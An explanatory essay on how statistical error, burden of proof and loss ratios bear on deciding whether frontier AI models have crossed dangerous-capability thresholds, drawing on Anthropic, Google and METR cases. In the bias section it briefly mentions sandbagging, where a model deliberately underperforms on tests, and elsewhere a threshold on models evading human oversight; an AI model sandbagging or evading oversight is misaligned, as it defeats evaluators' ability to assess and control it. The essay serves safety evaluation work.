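# Statistical uncertainty and error costs in deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold

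## What is being decided, and the two ways to get it wrong

Several AI developers have promised to put stronger safeguards on a model once it could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The stated level of dangerous capability that triggers such a promise is called a capability threshold, and the decision about whether a model has reached it is called a threshold determination. The people making this decision rely on test scores, small trials with volunteers and the opinions of specialists. All of this evidence is noisy and some of it is biased, so they will sometimes miss a model that has crossed the threshold, or announce a crossing that has not happened. Doctors who screen for disease face much the same problem, and most of the arithmetic below comes from medicine and radar.

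Developers write the thresholds themselves, in documents called frontier AI safety frameworks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Basing thresholds on capability is something of a compromise. People ultimately care about risk, meaning the probability and size of the harm, and aviation regulators do set limits directly on risk, such as a rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But they have decades of failure data, which AI lacks. The computing power that went into a model is easy to measure, but a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. The Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability an indirect proxy for risk, easier to measure than risk and closer to it than computing power, but does not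 settle how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

### What follows from each verdict

Two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrate the consequences of deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. A model reaches the first, roughly, when it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it. At that point Anthropic maintains protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), including automatic filters on conversations, special access rules for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

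The other threshold concerns AI research. A developer's models reach it if they could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automated research. For this threshold, Anthropic plans unusually ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging of its own AI development, and progress reports reviewed by at least one outside party. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate.

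After a "not crossed" verdict, the developer usually keeps the protections it already has. Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since superseded, the company could deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, but needed stronger safeguards first if the model had surpassed one. Developers can also make the decision less binary by acting before they are sure. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but conceded that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

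### Capability, score and decision

A model's true capability is what someone could achieve with it, or what it could achieve acting alone. For the biological threshold, this would be how much closer the model brings a novice to a working weapon. No one can ethically test this directly, so evaluators use indicators, which are tests, trials or surveys whose results serve as evidence about the threshold. One indicator is a set of questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, with human specialists' answers for comparison. The score estimates the capability. To make the decision, someone then picks a cut-off and acts according to which side the score falls on.

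The score may misstate what the model can do, or the cut-off may be in the wrong place. The Frontier Model Forum considers placing the cut-off one of the hardest problems in this kind of assessment, because evaluators have to translate a technical metric into a judgment about real barriers to harm. Some developers treat expert performance as the natural cut-off. If a novice using the model stays well below expert level on a key task, these developers conclude that the barrier remains. This assumes that novices well below expert level pose no unacceptable risk.

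A model's true capability can stay unknown long after the decision. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the AI research threshold. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed that judgment with access to unpublished data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed", according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, a separate question because the threshold marks a capability rather than a level of harm. More data did not settle whether the models had crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports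 that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible readings.

### The error table

Crossing the two possible states of the model with the two possible verdicts gives four outcomes.

| | Model is truly below the threshold | Model is truly above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer treats it as below | Correct clearance | Missed crossing (false negative) |
| Developer treats it as above | False alarm (false positive) | Correct detection |

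Two rates describe how well a test sorts models into these cells. Sensitivity is the share of models above the threshold that the test flags, so a test with 80% sensitivity misses one in five of them. Specificity is the share of models below the threshold that the test does not flag, so a test with 90% specificity falsely flags one in ten of them. Each rate describes only one column of the table. A test that flagged every model would have perfect sensitivity but be useless, so readers can learn little from a claim that a test "catches 95% of dangerous models" without also knowing its specificity.

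### Signal detection and the movable cut-off

Signal detection theory is the standard account of how the two errors relate. Radar researchers did much of the early work, trying to tell faint echoes from background noise. The American psychologist John Swets later played a large part in applying the theory to human perception and then to medical diagnosis.

Suppose that models below a threshold score 40 on average on some test, and models above it score 60. Individual scores scatter around each average with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 points, because of luck in which tasks the test happens to contain and in how the model happens to answer. If the scatter follows the usual bell curve, the two distributions overlap. A score of 52 could come from either side. Evaluators still have to put a cut-off somewhere, and this is what they get:

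| Cut-off score | Missed crossings, as a share of models truly above | False alarms, as a share of models truly below |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 7% | 31% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 55 | 31% | 7% |

Lowering the cut-off from 55 to 45 reduces missed crossings by more than three quarters but more than quadruples false alarms. Moving the cut-off cannot reduce both errors at once. A wartime sentry who reacts to every rustle makes the same trade, since he hears no better than in peacetime and has only lowered his cut-off. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the trade-offs a test offers by plotting its sensitivity against its false alarm rate at every possible cut-off.

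Only a better test reduces both errors at once. If evaluators halve the scatter to 5 points and leave the cut-off at 50, missed crossings and false alarms both fall to about 2%. The theory's measure of this improvement is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which rises from 2 to 4. The choice of cut-off for a given test depends instead on how harmful each error would be. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models on for further testing, because they consider missing a harmful capability worse than doing some extra work.

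The picture of two separate humps overstates how well a test can distinguish models close to the threshold. Capability is continuous, so a model slightly above the threshold will score almost exactly like one slightly below it. The two score distributions then overlap almost completely, and even a very good test will do little better than a coin flip at telling them apart. Any quoted sensitivity therefore applies to a particular range of models, and it will be highest if that range includes many that are far above the threshold.

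### A screening example

Sensitivity and specificity give the probability of a test result when it is already known whether the model has crossed the threshold. The person deciding has only the result and must work out how probable it is that the model has crossed. That calculation also requires a prior probability, which is how likely a crossing seemed before the test.

In a group of 1,000 models where 100 have crossed the threshold (a prior of 10%), a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 80 of those 100 and misses 20. Of the 900 that have not crossed, it clears 810 and wrongly flags 90. So 170 models get a positive result, and only 80 of them, about 47%, have crossed. Of the 830 with a negative result, 20 have crossed, or about 2.4%.

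The first figure is lower than the 80 or 90% many people expect because models below the threshold outnumber those above it nine to one, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more false flags than a good detection rate produces correct ones. A positive result therefore falls well short of proving that a model has crossed the threshold, but it raises the probability substantially, from 10% to 47%. Whether that justifies stronger safeguards depends on the error costs.

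A likelihood ratio gives the same answer in one step. It is the probability of a result if the threshold has been crossed, divided by the probability of that result if it has not. Here the ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8, for a positive result, and 20% divided by 90%, or about 0.22, for a negative one. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds. After a positive result, odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, which is the 47% probability calculated above.

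The same test that gave adequate reassurance about last year's model may not do so for this year's, because the prior can change even when the test's ratio does not. If a crossing already seemed as likely as not, a negative result from this test would leave an 18% chance that the model had crossed, against 2.4% in the earlier example. Developers meet this effect as their models improve. The Frontier Model Forum observes that even a large measurement error would not matter much for a model far from any threshold, while close to one a small gain on a benchmark (a standardised test) may correspond to real progress towards it.

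All of these inputs are harder to estimate for AI models than in medicine. A hospital can estimate the sensitivity of a quick test by comparing it with a slower, more reliable one. AI evaluators have no set of models that everyone agrees have crossed a threshold, so they can't check their tests in the same way. The 80% and 90% above are therefore illustrations, and any figures a developer used instead would rest partly on judgment.

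### Confidence intervals and power

A score is an estimate from a limited sample, and a confidence interval shows how far it could be off because of chance in the sampling. Over many repetitions, a method that produces 95% intervals will capture the true value 95% of the time. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

In one current case, METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The AI research threshold requires a doubling. Because 2 is well inside the interval, the estimate is compatible with either verdict and is too imprecise to be read as "just below" the threshold.

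Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. It is the study's counterpart of sensitivity, and it helps determine how strongly a null result counts as evidence against the effect. Suppose a trial has a 5% false alarm rate and 30% power to detect the amount of help that would count as a crossing, so it would miss that help 70% of the time. If the prior probability of a crossing is 10%, a null result lowers it only to about 7.6%. With 80% power, a null result would lower it to about 2.3%.

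### Random error and bias

The last few paragraphs concern random error, which would differ if evaluators ran the test again. More data reduces it. Quadrupling the sample from 100 to 400 questions halves the width of the interval around a 60% score, narrowing it to between 55% and 65%.

Bias is error that consistently pushes in the same direction, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. Its best-known source in capability testing is under-elicitation, which means failing to draw out what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. The Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model plans its steps and uses tools. It exploited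 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. Repeating the original test a hundred times would only have produced a narrow interval around 5%.

If poor elicitation took 10 points off every model's score in the signal detection example, models above the threshold would average 50, exactly the cut-off, and the test would miss half of them instead of 16%. False alarms would drop to about 2%, so an evaluator who looked only at false alarms would think the test had improved. Halving the scatter in the scores would still leave the test missing half of the models above the threshold.

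Scores have other biases too. Test questions that have leaked into a model's training data inflate its score, while refusals to answer and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, lower it. Test performance may also not carry over to real tasks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a 60% score on a standard set of cybersecurity questions supports a prediction about further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set. The speed-up estimate for Anthropic has this limitation too. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), notes that the estimate holds for the kinds of task that are easy to measure, and gives METR's own range for the true speed-up as 1.3 to 3, somewhat wider than the interval on the benchmark trend.

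Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but never an upper bound, because a failure may only show that the evaluators did not find the right method. This seems correct as a statement about proof. It matters less when deciding whether humans could misuse a model, because, as Barnett and Thiergart accept, evaluators then only need to be better than attackers at eliciting the capability. Developers try to get that advantage by testing versions of the model with fewer refusals and extra training on the dangerous task, and by allowing a margin for techniques that outsiders will discover after release. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that evaluations in 2024 met this standard, though they thought later models might need less elaborate scaffolding to show what they can do. The comparison with attackers does not help with a model that acts on its own,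 since it might use abilities that no evaluator had managed to elicit.

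## Stating the threshold as a claim and choosing the burden of proof

Evaluators need to know what claim they are testing before they can choose a sensible cut-off, but developers write most capability thresholds as ordinary sentences. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, called CB-1 (for "chemical and biological"), depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. OpenAI's equivalent, its "High" level, covers AI that can substantially assist the same kind of novice, according to *AI and biological risk*, a forecasting post on the online forum LessWrong. Two evaluators could agree on every number from the same trial and still disagree about whether the help was significant.

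A claim that a trial can test needs a quantity to measure, a population, the resources those people have, a cut-off and a required level of confidence. Here is an invented example:

> Given eight weeks and a teaching laboratory, people with an undergraduate science degree complete a harmless stand-in task at least 20 percentage points more often with the model than with internet search alone. The evaluators want 95% confidence before they act.

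The quantity here is the difference in success rates between the two groups. Evaluators call this kind of difference uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than with other tools.

### What the wording leaves open

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds include some of these items. The second, CB-2, covers novel weapons and is the more specific of the two because of footnotes in the current policy.

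| Item | CB-1 (known weapons) | CB-2 (novel weapons) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Significantly help", with no measure named | Whether the model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, with no measure named |
| Population | People with, for example, undergraduate science degrees | A team with recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Resources, with and without the model | Not stated | Millions of dollars; the comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
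| Cut-off | "Significantly" | Doing what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Required confidence | Not stated | Not stated |

The evaluator has to fill these gaps, and their choices can change how capable the same model appears. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety document it published with the model in June 2026, shows how much the choice of what to measure can matter. In one exercise, biologists paired with specialists in using language models designed a defence against a crop disease. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In another exercise, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps. An evaluator who measured time saved would report a very large effect, while one who counted plans without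 critical gaps would report none.

The choice of population matters because, in Anthropic's chemistry tests, the model gave more help to people who already knew more. The choice of comparison matters even more because the CB-1 wording does not specify what people without the model may use. An evaluator could give them a rival company's latest AI and find almost no uplift, however dangerous both models were. Anthropic prevents this in CB-2 by tying the comparison to the AI models of 2023.

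### Two burdens of proof

Even a fully specified claim needs a burden of proof, which determines the verdict when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer can presume that a model has not crossed the threshold until the evidence shows that it has, much as a criminal court presumes innocence. Or it can presume that the model has crossed the threshold until the evidence rules this out, which is closer to how regulators treat the safety of a new drug.

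Suppose 40 people attempt the stand-in task with the model and 40 without it. Fourteen of the first group succeed (35%) and eight of the second (20%). The measured uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 34.

Two developers with the same data, the same 20-point cut-off and the same required confidence can reach opposite verdicts if they start from different presumptions. A developer that presumes "not crossed" changes its verdict only if the whole interval lies above 20. The lower end is −4, so the verdict stays "not crossed". A developer that presumes "crossed" changes its verdict only if the whole interval lies below 20. The upper end is 34, so the verdict stays "crossed".

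I chose nothing unusual to get this result.

If the comparison group had eight successes and the 40 people using the model had from 9 to 23, the verdict would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

The interval also contains zero, so the developer could truthfully report that the trial found no statistically significant uplift. This would mean only that the trial could not show that the model helps at all. The report would sound reassuring even though the trial cannot exclude the 20-point gain that the threshold concerns.

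Evaluators must separately choose how much confidence to require. This trial would let them rule out a 20-point gain with two-thirds confidence, but not with 80%. A policy that requires a developer to "rule out" a capability without stating a confidence level therefore leaves open how strong the evidence must be.

### What developers do with inconclusive evidence

In October 2024 Anthropic adopted the second burden, replacing a set of prespecified tests with a requirement to make an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. The company explained that fixed tests could miss emerging risks or be too cautious. It set no confidence level for the new requirement and asked only for "informal estimates" of how much further a model's capabilities might grow.

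This burden of proof determined which protections Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025. The company had run about ten kinds of evaluation, including uplift trials, virology problems and red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the level of help that called for ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with them, although it had not shown that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under the ordinary protections, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still listed it as the most capable model under them.

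The current policy, in force since July 2026, no longer contains the affirmative-case rule. Anthropic now commits to discussing in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, but it sets no default verdict or numerical confidence level. The closest thing to a standard of proof is the phrase "strong argument", which applies to the later question of whether the safeguards contain the risk once a model has crossed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews developers' safety documents, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic both makes the argument and judges whether it is strong. He argues that a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment and that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the arguments.

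Google DeepMind (2025) states that it applies safeguards before a model reaches one of its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The Decoder reported that Google's model Deep Think may have reached an early-warning level for weapons of mass destruction, and that Google took precautions while it was still evaluating the risk.

Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, goes further. Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds", according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's review. These thresholds concern help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and the model's ability to evade human oversight. Google added safeguards in response. "Approaching" is a very easy standard to meet, because a model can approach a threshold while remaining well short of it. The passage also gives no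 probability, so readers can't tell whether Google thinks a crossing is likely or only conceivable. Mowshowitz notes that developers increasingly run many tests and then judge the overall picture, which he thinks works only where the people in charge take safety seriously.

### One model, two defaults

Anthropic's verdicts on Mythos 5 were that it met CB-1 and did not meet CB-2. The company handled doubt differently in the two cases.

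The automated evidence on CB-1 was mixed. Anthropic had set in advance the scores it would consider notable. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.77 and 0.91 against a mark of 0.80. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.56, while experts averaged 0.221. On a test of evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, it produced workable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens, and even the lower level of concern required all 10. Someone who presumed "not crossed" could have cited the two missed marks to defend that presumption. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident either way, but that the wider evidence would lead it to classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

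CB-2 was a closer call. Anthropic placed the model "near the border" and called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from the crop-disease exercise, where two of the three teams of generalist biologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists. But testers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and tended to carry out flawed plans even when it had noticed the flaws. Anthropic concluded that the model did not replace most forms of world-class expertise, though it might in a few areas.

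Anthropic never states a default for CB-2, but some of its reasoning works as if the default were "not crossed". It could not test whether the model's biological designs would work, and it lists this among the limitations that weigh against a crossing. Under the burden it used for CB-1, the same gap would have been a reason not to clear the model. Anthropic also discounted impressive test results because AI tends to do worse in real settings. That may well be right, but it is another doubt counted only against a crossing.

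Anthropic still put new biology filters on Fable 5, the generally available version of the model, and planned to give only vetted users access to the unfiltered biological capabilities. It rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

In September 2026 Anthropic reached the same two verdicts for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. It criticised how much the verdict depended on the judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and the lack of any disclosed third-party check on the chemical and biological findings. Its agreement gives the verdict some support, but it is based only on what Anthropic chose to publish.

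### Rewording a threshold near the line

Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 shortly before applying it to Mythos 5. The policy's changelog dates the change to 26 May 2026, about two weeks before the model's release. Commentators discussed the change in August, when the company published a new risk report. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, preserves the earlier wording.

| | Earlier wording | Wording since 26 May 2026 | Effect |
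|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | Harder to meet |
| Whom it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Well-resourced teams | Unclear |
| Harm the weapon could cause | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to meet |

The first change probably matters most for Mythos 5. In February, Anthropic judged that its best model at the time could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced groups making novel weapons. In June, it wrote that Mythos 5 could probably help expert teams develop such weapons faster and "materially increase their chances of success". That is significant help in the ordinary sense, but it is not substitution, so the model could fall short of the new threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters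 off* reported that by August, Anthropic was saying its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift without meeting the threshold.

Mythos 5 would not necessarily have crossed the threshold under the old wording, which also required weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic said it changed the wording to match more closely the threat that worried it. The new wording also helps evaluators because it specifies the team's resources and the comparison, and a trial can test generalists using the model against specialists, roughly as the crop-disease exercise did.

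Redefining a threshold when a model is already close to it is a problem even if the new definition is better, because it resembles choosing a cut-off after seeing the scores. Any error rate calculated for the original rule no longer applies, since the developer might have chosen a different rule had the results been different. Outsiders can't tell an honest clarification from a convenient one, and the developer may not be able to either.

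In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He also expects developers to reword a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as if it had crossed when it plainly poses the danger the rule was about. He thinks companies' decisions have mostly been sensible so far, but argues that a commitment made in advance should sometimes bind a company even after it comes to think the commitment mistaken, and that the bar for changing a rule in response to a pending release should be much higher. With little effort, developers could partly address this by reporting the verdict under both the old and new wordings for the first few models after a change.

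### Does unclear evidence drift towards "not crossed"?

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 LessWrong post written in response to the Mythos 5 verdict, argues that the burden of proof pushes verdicts towards "not crossed" without anyone acting in bad faith. Testing a complete biological weapon would be unethical, so evaluators can only test parts of the process. They need evidence that the model comes close to enabling the whole process before they can declare a crossing, but they can deny one by citing any part that is missing or uncertain. Developers may still add safeguards after a "not crossed" verdict, but at their own discretion. The post proposes intermediate warning levels that evidence about individual steps could trigger.

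Suppose that making a weapon takes six steps, and that when a model really can help with all of them, evaluators have a 90% chance of demonstrating each one. If the tests are independent, evaluators will demonstrate all six only 53% of the time, so a rule that requires all six would miss nearly half of true crossings.

A weapon requires every step, however, so if evaluators have shown that one step is beyond both the model and its users, they have a strong reason to conclude "not crossed". The bias arises when they treat a step they could not test as one the model failed. The Mythos 5 verdict contains both kinds of reasoning. Testers observed the weak ideas and poor judgment, but nobody knows whether the untested designs would have worked.

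The drift also does not happen everywhere. Unclear evidence led to stronger safeguards for Opus 4, a "crossed" verdict for Mythos 5 on CB-1, and new safeguards for Argon. The post describes what happens when a developer presumes "not crossed" and defines the threshold by an outcome it cannot test, and changing the presumption removes the drift.

The objection to requiring developers to rule out a crossing is that they may soon be unable to clear any new model. A verdict that is the same for every model has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives readers no information about the latest one. This has more or less happened with CB-1. Anthropic now deploys the relevant filters with all its recent frontier models and acknowledges that it may analyse a threshold in less detail when the safeguards are already in place. On the virology questions with images, its four most recent models in the comparison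 scored between 0.47 and 0.57, at least twice the expert average, so that test can no longer help clear any of them. In 2025, the same requirement still led to different verdicts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

A run of "cannot rule out" verdicts may be correct, since newer models are generally more capable. It is a failure only if the tests could not have cleared a model that was below the threshold. Readers cannot tell which is the case from the verdict alone, so the developer should also publish its estimate, the interval around it and the result that would have changed the verdict.

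On balance, the objection is weak against presuming that a model has crossed CB-1, because the safeguards already exist and extending them to one more model costs relatively little. It is stronger for CB-2, where Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. A false alarm there could cause large losses, and a missed crossing could cause far larger ones. A developer can reasonably use different burdens of proof for the two thresholds if it announces them before testing and can defend the loss ratio behind each (the loss from a missed crossing divided by the loss from a false alarm).

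## Setting the decision rule from the costs of error

Once a developer has decided how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm, it can use this loss ratio to calculate how likely a crossing must be before stronger safeguards are worth having. It can also calculate whether another test could change its decision about those safeguards.

### Deriving the rule

Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, given all the evidence so far. If the developer treats the model as above the threshold, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is 1 − *p* times the cost of a false alarm. If it treats the model as below, it will be wrong with probability *p*, and its expected loss is *p* times the cost of a missed crossing. Treating the model as above the threshold is the better choice when

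> *p* × cost of a missed crossing > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Dividing both sides by the cost of a false alarm leaves only the loss ratio, *L*:

> *p* × *L* > 1 − *p*

Adding *p* to both sides gives *p* × (1 + *L*) > 1, so the developer should treat the model as having crossed when

> *p* > 1 / (1 + *L*)

If the two errors are equally bad (*L* = 1), the cut-off is 50%. It falls to 1/11, or about 9%, if a missed crossing is 10 times worse, and to 1/101, or about 1%, if it is 100 times worse.

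The cost of each error is how much worse the outcome of the wrong decision is than that of the right one in the same situation. The cost of a missed crossing is therefore the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, minus what the safeguards would have cost.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to decisions about releasing AI models. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) applies it to factories, setting the highest acceptable probability of failure based only on the relative costs of wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting.

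The rule also acts as a burden of proof, because it settles what a developer does when the evidence is inconclusive. Such evidence leaves the probability of a crossing close to the prior, and the loss ratio *L* determines whether that is high enough to act on. With a prior of 10%, a developer with a loss ratio of 10 would apply the safeguards, while one with a loss ratio of 5 (a cut-off of about 17%) would not.

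### Applying it to the screening example

In the earlier screening example, where the prior was 10%, the three loss ratios lead to different decisions:

| Loss ratio | Probability cut-off | Verdict after a negative result (2.4%) | Verdict after a positive result (47%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 10 | About 9% | Not crossed | Crossed |
| 100 | About 1% | Crossed | Crossed |

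For this test and this prior, the result affects the decision only if the loss ratio *L* is between about 1.1 and 40. At a ratio of 1, even a positive result doesn't justify applying the safeguards, because a crossing is still slightly less likely than not. At 10, the developer should follow the test result. At 100, it should apply the safeguards even after a negative result, because the remaining 2.4% chance of a crossing is too high.

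Kaur rearranges the rule to find how strong a reassuring result must be. Its likelihood ratio can be at most 1 divided by the product of *L* and the prior odds. With *L* at 100 and prior odds of 1 to 9, that limit is 0.09. A negative result in the screening example is too weak, because its ratio of 0.22 is about two and a half times the limit.

### The value of further testing

A test is worth running only if it lowers the expected loss. The table below compares three policies for the screening example, with the loss from one false alarm as the unit.

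| Loss ratio | Apply safeguards without testing | Neither test nor apply safeguards | Test and follow the result | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 10.00 | 2.09 | 0 |

At a loss ratio of 10, the best policy without the test has an expected loss of 0.90 times the cost of a false alarm. The test reduces this to 0.29 times that cost, a saving of 0.61. If a false alarm would cost $10 million, the developer should be willing to pay up to $6.1 million to run the test.

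At a loss ratio of 100, this test is worth nothing alone, but running two such tests can be worthwhile. Suppose the second test is as accurate as the first, their errors are independent, and the developer applies safeguards if either is positive. The expected loss is then 0.57, compared with 0.90 for applying safeguards without testing. Two negative results would lower the probability of a crossing to about 0.5%, which is below the cut-off. These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. If both tests fail to draw out the same hidden ability, the second negative result adds almost no evidence against a crossing.

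Doctors have used this kind of reasoning for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat immediately if it is above the higher one, and test only if it is in between.

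The same calculation for the screening test, ignoring what the test itself costs, gives these ranges for the prior probability of a crossing:

| Loss ratio | Wait if the prior is below | Test if the prior is between | Apply safeguards now if the prior is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% and 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 1.2% and 31% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 0.12% and 4.3% | 4.3% |

The middle range narrows if the test itself has a cost. At a loss ratio of 10, a test that costs a tenth as much as a false alarm shrinks the range from 1.2–31% to about 2.5–28%.

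AI developers can also apply safeguards while they test and remove them if the results are reassuring, an option this scheme leaves out. Google did roughly this when it took precautions with Deep Think before it had finished evaluating the model. A false alarm that lasts three weeks does much less harm than one that lasts a year, so the loss ratio for a temporary safeguard is higher, and the developer should apply it at a lower probability that the model has crossed the threshold. This assumes that developers would remove the safeguards afterwards, which is uncertain.

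### Treatment thresholds and decision curves

Pauker and Kassirer's rule for treating a patient when no further test is available has the same form as the rule above. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*). Here *B* is how much better off treatment makes a sick patient and *H* is how much worse off it makes a healthy one, so *B*/*H* is the loss ratio.

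Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice. This happens when doctors define a disease by the event the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a new blood clot. The chance of a clot then counts toward both the probability of disease and the harm from leaving it untreated.

A capability threshold can cause the same confusion if its wording refers to harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks requires enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Under that wording, an evaluator could reasonably judge a crossing less likely because few people would attempt an attack. If the evaluator then also lowers the cost of a missed crossing because attackers are rare, they have reduced the estimated danger twice for the same reason.

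Doctors can also infer a loss ratio from a decision. Suppose a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains that this means he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. People who can't say how many times worse a missed crossing would be than a false alarm may find it easier to say at what probability of a crossing they would want the safeguards on.

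Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) turned this idea into a method for comparing tests. For a loss ratio *L*, a test's net benefit is the share of all cases it flags correctly minus 1/*L* times the share it flags falsely. In the screening example with a loss ratio of 10, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.09/10, or 0.071. Flagging every model would score 0.010 and flagging none would score 0.

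A decision curve plots these scores across a range of cut-offs, so people who weigh the errors differently can use the same graph. Such curves would be useful for AI evaluations, but they require estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which evaluators mostly lack.

### Fixed error rates and the 5% convention

The statistical tests that most scientists learn take a different approach, which owes much to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run, and gave up on establishing whether any particular hypothesis is true. An investigator limits how often the rule rejects a true hypothesis, say to one time in a hundred, and then looks for the rule that most often rejects false ones. If the hypothesis is that a model has not crossed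 a capability threshold, this means limiting the false alarm rate and then missing as few crossings as possible.

This method needs neither a prior nor a loss ratio, so outsiders can check it more easily. But a developer can't infer from a false alarm rate alone how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold, and a good long-run average doesn't offer much reassurance if a single missed crossing could be catastrophic.

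Neyman and Pearson thought the appropriate error rate depended on the problem. They compared the choice to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which depends on the punishment and on the danger from releasing criminals. They wrote that an investigator could use mathematics to work out how to control the two errors, but had to decide how to balance them.

The popular 5% level has even less authority. The statistician R. A. Fisher called one in twenty "an arbitrary, but convenient, level of significance" in a 1929 article on psychical research, which Salsburg's *The Lady Tasting Tea* quotes. Fisher also wanted scientists to reserve judgment on an isolated significant result until they could reproduce it. A developer may not have time to reproduce a result before a scheduled release.

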